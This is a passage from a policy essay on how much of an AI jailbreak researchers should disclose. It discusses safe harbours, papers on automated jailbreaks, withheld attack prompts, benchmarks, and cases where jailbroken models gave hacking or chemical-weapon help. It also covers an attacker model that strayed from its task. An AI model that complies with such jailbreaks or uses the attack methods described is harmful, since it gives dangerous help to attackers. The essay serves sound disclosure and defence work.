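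The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption that October, and the Librarian agreed. The Office recognised that the research was important, but concluded that the obstacles the researchers described came mostly from companies' terms and account controls, which an exemption from copyright law would not remove. This was a fairly mild defeat for the researchers, since it implied that copyright law was not their main problem. An exemption would have removed one possible legal threat, but it would not have reopened closed accounts. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

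### Safe harbour for people who test models

If company rules are the main obstacle, companies can change them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people who tested their models in good faith and followed their disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour), and not to close those people's accounts for the testing (a technical safe harbour).

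Some companies already had legal safe harbours for ordinary security research. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its own to cover model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic kept the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This makes their protection much less valuable, because researchers need it most when the company is angry about their results.

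Longpre returned to the subject in 2025 as one of more than 30 researchers who proposed that companies give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose flaws publicly. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes him describing the existing arrangements as "a little bit of the Wild West". Some people posted jailbreaks on X, others told one company about a flaw that affected several, and others kept quiet because they feared a ban or prosecution. A safe harbour could reduce both public posting and silence by making a private report less risky than either.

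Developers worry that criminals would exploit such promises. Someone who loses an account for asking a model how to make a nerve agent could claim to be a researcher, and the company may be unable to tell from the messages alone whether the claim is true.

This objection is weak when applied to the legal promise. Few people planning a chemical attack would be deterred by a lawsuit over terms of service, and the police can still investigate them even if a company promises not to sue. One of the researchers in Park and Thomas's study said more generally that real adversaries ignore terms of service.

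The objection is much stronger against the promise not to close accounts, because closing an account does stop a criminal, at least for a while. A company that had to keep open the account of everyone who claimed to be a researcher would lose one of its better safeguards. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for testers in advance, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals from people whose accounts were closed. Vouching is safer, but it shuts out the amateurs who find many jailbreaks. Amateurs could appeal, though only after the company had interrupted their work. There seems to be no reason not to offer both and require advance approval for anyone who wants to test whether a model will help with weapons.

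Anonymous reporting gives finders some protection, since nobody can sue a person they can't identify. Of the 12 systems for reporting AI flaws that *FLARE-AI* surveyed in 2026, only three accepted anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure. But anonymity protects a jailbreaker less than it would protect a lock-picker, because the developer of a hosted model has a record of the prompts and can compare them with the report to find the account that sent them. An anonymous finder also gives up any reward.

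A safe harbour for testing does not by itself allow anyone to publish. Anthropic's policy on ordinary security flaws asks finders to wait for its written permission before publishing, and a company could easily make its promise not to sue depend on the same condition. It could then block publication by contract, without having to convince anybody that publication was dangerous, whereas Volkswagen needed a High Court judge to block it. To prevent this, the promise would have to protect finders who publish after a fixed period even if the company still objects, and specify in advance which details they must leave out.

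## How much of a jailbreak to publish

A researcher who is free to publish a jailbreak still has to decide how much of it to publish. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues published nearly everything. Their paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described a program that searched for jailbreaks automatically, and they released the code. Some of the jailbreaks worked on hosted models, so the researchers told those models' developers before publishing.

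"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" defended publishing its jailbreak technique by arguing that it was simple, that similar ones had already appeared in print, and that any determined team would have found it. The paper argued that publication would add little harm for the time being, because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating, but that the risk would grow as people let models act on their own. It also questioned whether anyone could repair the underlying weakness, although developers might block the specific examples it included.

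Hobbs and Dodd had also argued that criminals already knew about the weaknesses. But Zou and colleagues made the claim about the models of 2023, which could give a criminal far less help than those of 2026. Researchers still use what Zou and colleagues released. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used 520 of their harmful requests, along with other material, to train a model that writes jailbreaks for testing other models.

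### What researchers now keep back

Recent papers are more guarded. Owiredu-Ashley tested the trained attacker against three leading models in 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogued 41 ways in which language models come to act on input they should not trust. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), produced for a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, measured how well eight open-weight models resist known jailbreaks.

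| Paper | Open to everyone | Restricted | Who may see the restricted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Test procedure, cleaned examples, scoring rules, summary results | Full transcripts | Affected developers and peer reviewers |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Code, conversation logs, scores | Attack prompts and two of the five test tasks | Researchers who ask the author |
| Maple and colleagues | An overall grade for each model, and results by type of harm averaged over all eight | Prompts, attack code, full records | Authorised auditors and researchers |

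Schwarz replaced file paths, system commands and the locations of passwords in the examples with neutral placeholders, but kept the order of the steps because it shows how the model went wrong. The placeholders mainly stop beginners, who can't run the examples as published, but a competent programmer could probably fill in some of the gaps.

Schwarz also offers reviewers and affected developers a cryptographic commitment, which can prove that nobody has changed a withheld file. The researcher runs the file through a public formula called a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and gives them the string. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, but anyone who later receives the file can run the formula again and check that the strings match. If even one letter has changed, they won't. The researcher needs to add random text to a short prompt first, because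 otherwise someone could test guesses against the string. The researchers in the Volkswagen case used a digital fingerprint of this kind for their withheld paper.

A commitment does not prove that a jailbreak worked, since a researcher can commit to a false transcript as easily as to a true one. It is still useful, and researchers have little reason to offer it only to reviewers, because publishing the string takes no effort and does not help attackers.

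Owiredu-Ashley's choices are harder to defend. The paper withholds the exact prompts because they could help attackers, but it also says that no developer was warned because the general approach was already well known. Prompts that could help attackers should be sent to the companies that could block them. Three of the four jailbreaks worked on the first message, and all three of the AI judges gave them the top score. The paper also lists the trained attacker among its releases. Of the five levels of detail, that is a ready-made tool, which goes further than the withheld prompts. The attacker was unreliable, though, and sometimes refused to attack or strayed from its task.

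### MLCommons and the weakest model

MLCommons has become more open about results while keeping its attacks secret. The first version of its benchmark, in October 2025, did not name the models tested. MLCommons withheld the attack prompts "following cybersecurity norms". The comparison with cybersecurity is loose, because software researchers such as Google's Project Zero publish technical details after a deadline, while MLCommons has announced no date for releasing its prompts.

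In June 2026 MLCommons issued a statement titled *The patch model is breaking* and a revised benchmarking policy. The policy covers how much notice developers get, when they may refuse publication, and whether MLCommons names the models whose results it holds back. Maple and colleagues applied the policy in their October paper. All eight models had open weights, so a developer could refuse publication only if its licence prohibited benchmarking, and none of the licences did.

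They point out that an ordinary report describes one flaw, whereas a benchmark publicly compares products and can show an attacker which one to choose. In their tests, known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent overall, and from 3.65 to 17.85 per cent for requests about weapons of mass destruction. They publish the weapons figure only as an average over all eight models and do not expect ever to be more specific. Someone who wants help with a weapon therefore can't use the results to decide which model to download.

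Maple and colleagues treat every release as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm rather than the most likely one. Among other things, they ask whether attackers lack information or materials, because a published jailbreak matters less if materials are the obstacle. They treated child sexual exploitation differently, because child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help the organisations that deal with such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results once it can state a margin of error.

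FAR.AI was bolder with its AI Security Leaderboard in July. It named the models, put a price on breaking each one, and printed excerpts from real jailbreaks, though it held some attacks back. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker could find a way to get hacking help from Grok 4.5 for $24. Criminals can learn from this where to start. But Grok 4.5 is a hosted model, and FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found has a known defence, so the developer can respond to the embarrassment by adding defences. The two organisations' choices are less contradictory than they look, because nobody can withdraw the models that MLCommons tested.

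### What governments and conferences ask for

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED) for a network of government AI institutes, recommends openness by default. It makes an exception for jailbreaks because a full account would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the model. Under its advice, developers get detailed findings, trusted bodies such as government institutes may get sensitive material under controls, and the public gets a general description that does not let readers infer the technique.

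This is close to the locksmiths' rule, except that the public still learns how the test worked and how the model performed. Building managers would have been much better off if locksmiths had told them that much about master keys.

Academic conferences leave more to the author. In its call for papers for 2025, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy considered it ethical to warn the makers of affected systems 45 to 90 days before publication, a range that matches the deadlines of CERT/CC and Project Zero. Since 2025, USENIX Security has expected authors to share their code and data or explain why they can't. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, asks authors to describe the safeguards they have put on any data or models that people could easily misuse. None of these rules limits how much of a jailbreak a paper may contain. The USENIX rule encourages release, but authors can withhold a prompt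 if they give a good reason.

### Pliny's exception

Many jailbreakers never submit a paper. The best known, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, usually posts working prompts publicly online. SecurityWeek reported that soon after Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" it by getting around its safeguards. Anthropic disputed the claim.

In July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it out of concern that governments might ban models. The concern was understandable, since US officials had forced Fable 5 off the market only a month earlier. Researchers usually give a different reason. Schwarz and MLCommons, for example, withhold prompts because criminals might use them.

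Withholding a jailbreak prompt is a poor way to prevent a ban. The order against Fable 5 followed a private report from Amazon, and officials could react the same way to an announcement that a jailbreak exists, even if it left out the prompt. Jailbreaks also don't always lead to bans. *Policy Pulse* reported that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours of the model's public launch on 9 July. At the end of the month, OpenAI was still inviting people to test the model's biological safeguards.

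If the jailbreak was real, Pliny's restraint kept it from people who would have copied it. But outsiders could not tell whether it was real, and unless Pliny also reported it privately, the developer did not know what to fix.

### What withholding costs

The benchmark by Maple and colleagues shows why outsiders need to check such work. People couldn't read every answer, so the researchers used AI judges to flag the unsafe ones. On the answers that people also checked, the AI judges wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the harmless ones and missed 16.4 per cent of the harmful ones. The first error rate can't apply to the whole test, because the judges would then have flagged at least 37.9 per cent of all answers, and the reported figure under attack was 18.65 per cent. Either the answers that people checked were harder to judge than the rest, or somebody adjusted the results, and an outsider with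 the full records could find out which.

The usual reply is that selected readers can do the checking. This works if the readers are independent, but so far Maple and colleagues mention only one review of their attack code, by a member of MLCommons. It also matters who counts as trustworthy, and ISED has developers and government institutes in mind. Schwarz and Owiredu-Ashley, who both work without an institution, might struggle to get access to others' restricted files. Locksmiths also had trouble deciding whom to teach, and in practice they trusted other locksmiths.

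Withholding the prompts also hurts defenders, because a developer can't test a model against a jailbreak it has never seen. One solution is to give the prompts privately to every affected developer, as Schwarz does on request. Maple and colleagues would give developers only a description of the general weakness, because a developer who had the test prompts could train a model to pass the test without making it safer. Both approaches are reasonable, since Schwarz was reporting weaknesses and MLCommons wants to reuse its test. A finder could combine them by sending the developer half the examples and keeping the rest to check the fix.

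A developer may also deny a jailbreak that nobody else can examine. Demonstrations convinced people in 1851 when descriptions had not, and a finder who withholds the prompt offers only a description. But a demonstration may need only one credible witness, as Marc Weber Tobias was for Blaze's attack on master keys. A finder who expects a denial should have an expert who works for neither side reproduce the jailbreak, and then publish the expert's verdict.

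Sometimes a whole report goes unpublished, including the harmless parts. The Decoder describes an exercise in which testers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, using a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Political pressure stopped publication of the finished report. Company representatives had attended the exercise, so some developers could still learn from the results. But the testers had also found that some of NIST's categories were too vague to be useful, and publishing that finding could not have helped any attacker. Researchers can reduce the risk of having their work suppressed by announcing before they start what they will publish and when.

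### Three questions for a finder

A finder can mostly decide how much of a jailbreak to publish by asking whether it is already public, whether anyone can repair it soon, and how serious the misuse could be. Finders are getting more help with the last question. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on the one for software flaws.

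The table applies the questions to four cases and shows the most detail that three of the positions would seem to let someone publish. The entries are inferences, since Hobbs and Dodd never considered software and people within each camp disagree. The table omits trade secrecy because the result would barely vary between cases. The public would learn at most that a jailbreak exists, and professionals would share the rest.

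| Case | Publicity, as in 1853 | Coordinated disclosure | A stricter rule for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor known trick | Working example | Method at once, working example after a fix | Method |
| Universal jailbreak, responsive developer | Working example | Method, after a fix | Kind of weakness, after a fix |
| Universal jailbreak, silent developer | Working example, at once | Method, after a deadline | That it exists, with the developer's name |
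| Bypass for an open-weight model | Working example | Method, after a warning to hosting companies | Kind of weakness, or more if the bypass adds little |

### A minor trick that people already know

This is the easiest case because attackers already know the trick, the developer can usually block a particular wording quickly, and misuse would do little damage. Everyone outside the trade-secrecy camp would let a researcher explain the method, but they disagree about whether to publish the exact prompt. The strictest would leave it out because a beginner could paste it.

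The main difficulty is deciding whether a trick is known and minor. Owiredu-Ashley was right that the general approaches had appeared in earlier papers, but nobody had published those particular prompts. Known techniques can also combine into something serious. The AI Security Leaderboard's researchers, for example, built universal jailbreaks largely from published material. Someone who finds a jailbreak should therefore judge how new and serious the whole jailbreak is, rather than judging its parts separately.

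If a jailbreak really is minor, publishing the method immediately does no significant harm and saves other researchers from having to rediscover it. The finder should still send the prompt to the developer, which takes a few minutes, and could wait a week or so before publishing it.

### A universal jailbreak and a developer that answers

Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak that gets hacking help from Fable 5, and attackers don't have it. Misuse could do serious harm, and Anthropic accepts reports of such jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, trade secrecy and the stricter rule, the finder should tell Anthropic and publish nothing useful to attackers until the flaw is fixed. Only the argument of 1853 supports publishing earlier, and it was strong in large part because lockmakers did nothing about the weaknesses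 in their locks.

The three positions differ on what to publish after the repair. Someone used to software would publish the method, as Project Zero does, so that other developers and researchers can learn from it. Supporters of a stricter rule would reply that a software patch usually removes the flaw, whereas a blocked jailbreak may work again if slightly reworded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's narrower NDAs fall between the two, since they would allow a general account but not the full prompts or harmful answers.

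How general the description should be depends on the kind of misuse. For hacking, it seems right to explain the method once the developer has blocked it and other developers have had time to test their own models. Defenders can use the explanation, and software owners can patch flaws that a jailbroken model finds. For biological weapons, the finder should publish only the kind of weakness. Researchers could still get the details privately from the finder or the developer, and publishing too much could do permanent harm.

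### A universal jailbreak and a developer that doesn't answer

The positions are furthest apart here. Hobbs and Dodd would expect only publicity to make the developer act. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher publishes the method once the deadline passes. Supporters of a stricter rule would object that a deadline is a threat to publish, and that some jailbreaks should not be published even after it passes.

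Barton-Cooper faced this choice after SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply to his report. Ten months after he reported the jailbreak, he and Gleave named the company and said its model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, but did not publish the method. Customers and officials therefore learned from their article that the company had ignored a serious warning, while attackers learned little beyond which model to try. FAR.AI had already named a SpaceXAI model as the easiest to break a few days earlier.

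Every position except strict trade secrecy could accept an announcement of this kind, but ten months is a long wait. A finder could tell a coordinator or a government body after a week or two without an answer, and make the announcement after a month. Other developers should be told privately at the same time, in case their models have the same weakness.

If the company still does nothing, how much to publish depends mostly on how serious the misuse could be. For a jailbreak that helps with ordinary hacking, the earlier calculation favours publishing after a deadline over indefinite silence, provided the developer could repair the weakness quickly. The finder could describe the kind of weakness first and the method some weeks later, and still leave out the prompt. For a jailbreak that helps with chemical or biological weapons, even the method is too much to publish, because the harm could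 be irreversible. The finder then has to rely on officials, customers and the press, and the company may never repair the weakness.

Some finders won't accept that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft flaws, and treat the episode as a warning to companies that make legal threats or break their promises. A developer that ignores reports is relying on strangers to be careful with its jailbreaks.

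### A bypass for an open-weight model

The developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. This removes the main reason for publishing a bypass, which is to get it fixed, and the main reason for waiting, which is to give the developer time to fix it. If the bypass also works on hosted models, the rules for a universal jailbreak apply.

If a jailbreak works only on an open model, the positions on publishing it are surprisingly close. Attackers can usually get round the model's safeguards anyway, so publishing the method adds little risk, even by the standards of people who want a stricter rule for AI. Publishing it may also help developers build the next model. Coordinated disclosure would add a warning to the companies that run the model for customers, since they can install a filter. A week or two's notice is probably enough.

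The severity of the possible harm can still change how much to publish. If no altered copies of the model are available and its safeguards are hard to remove, publishing a bypass gives attackers something new that nobody can take back. If such a model could also give real help with a biological weapon, the finder should publish only the kind of weakness and consider carefully whether to name the model.
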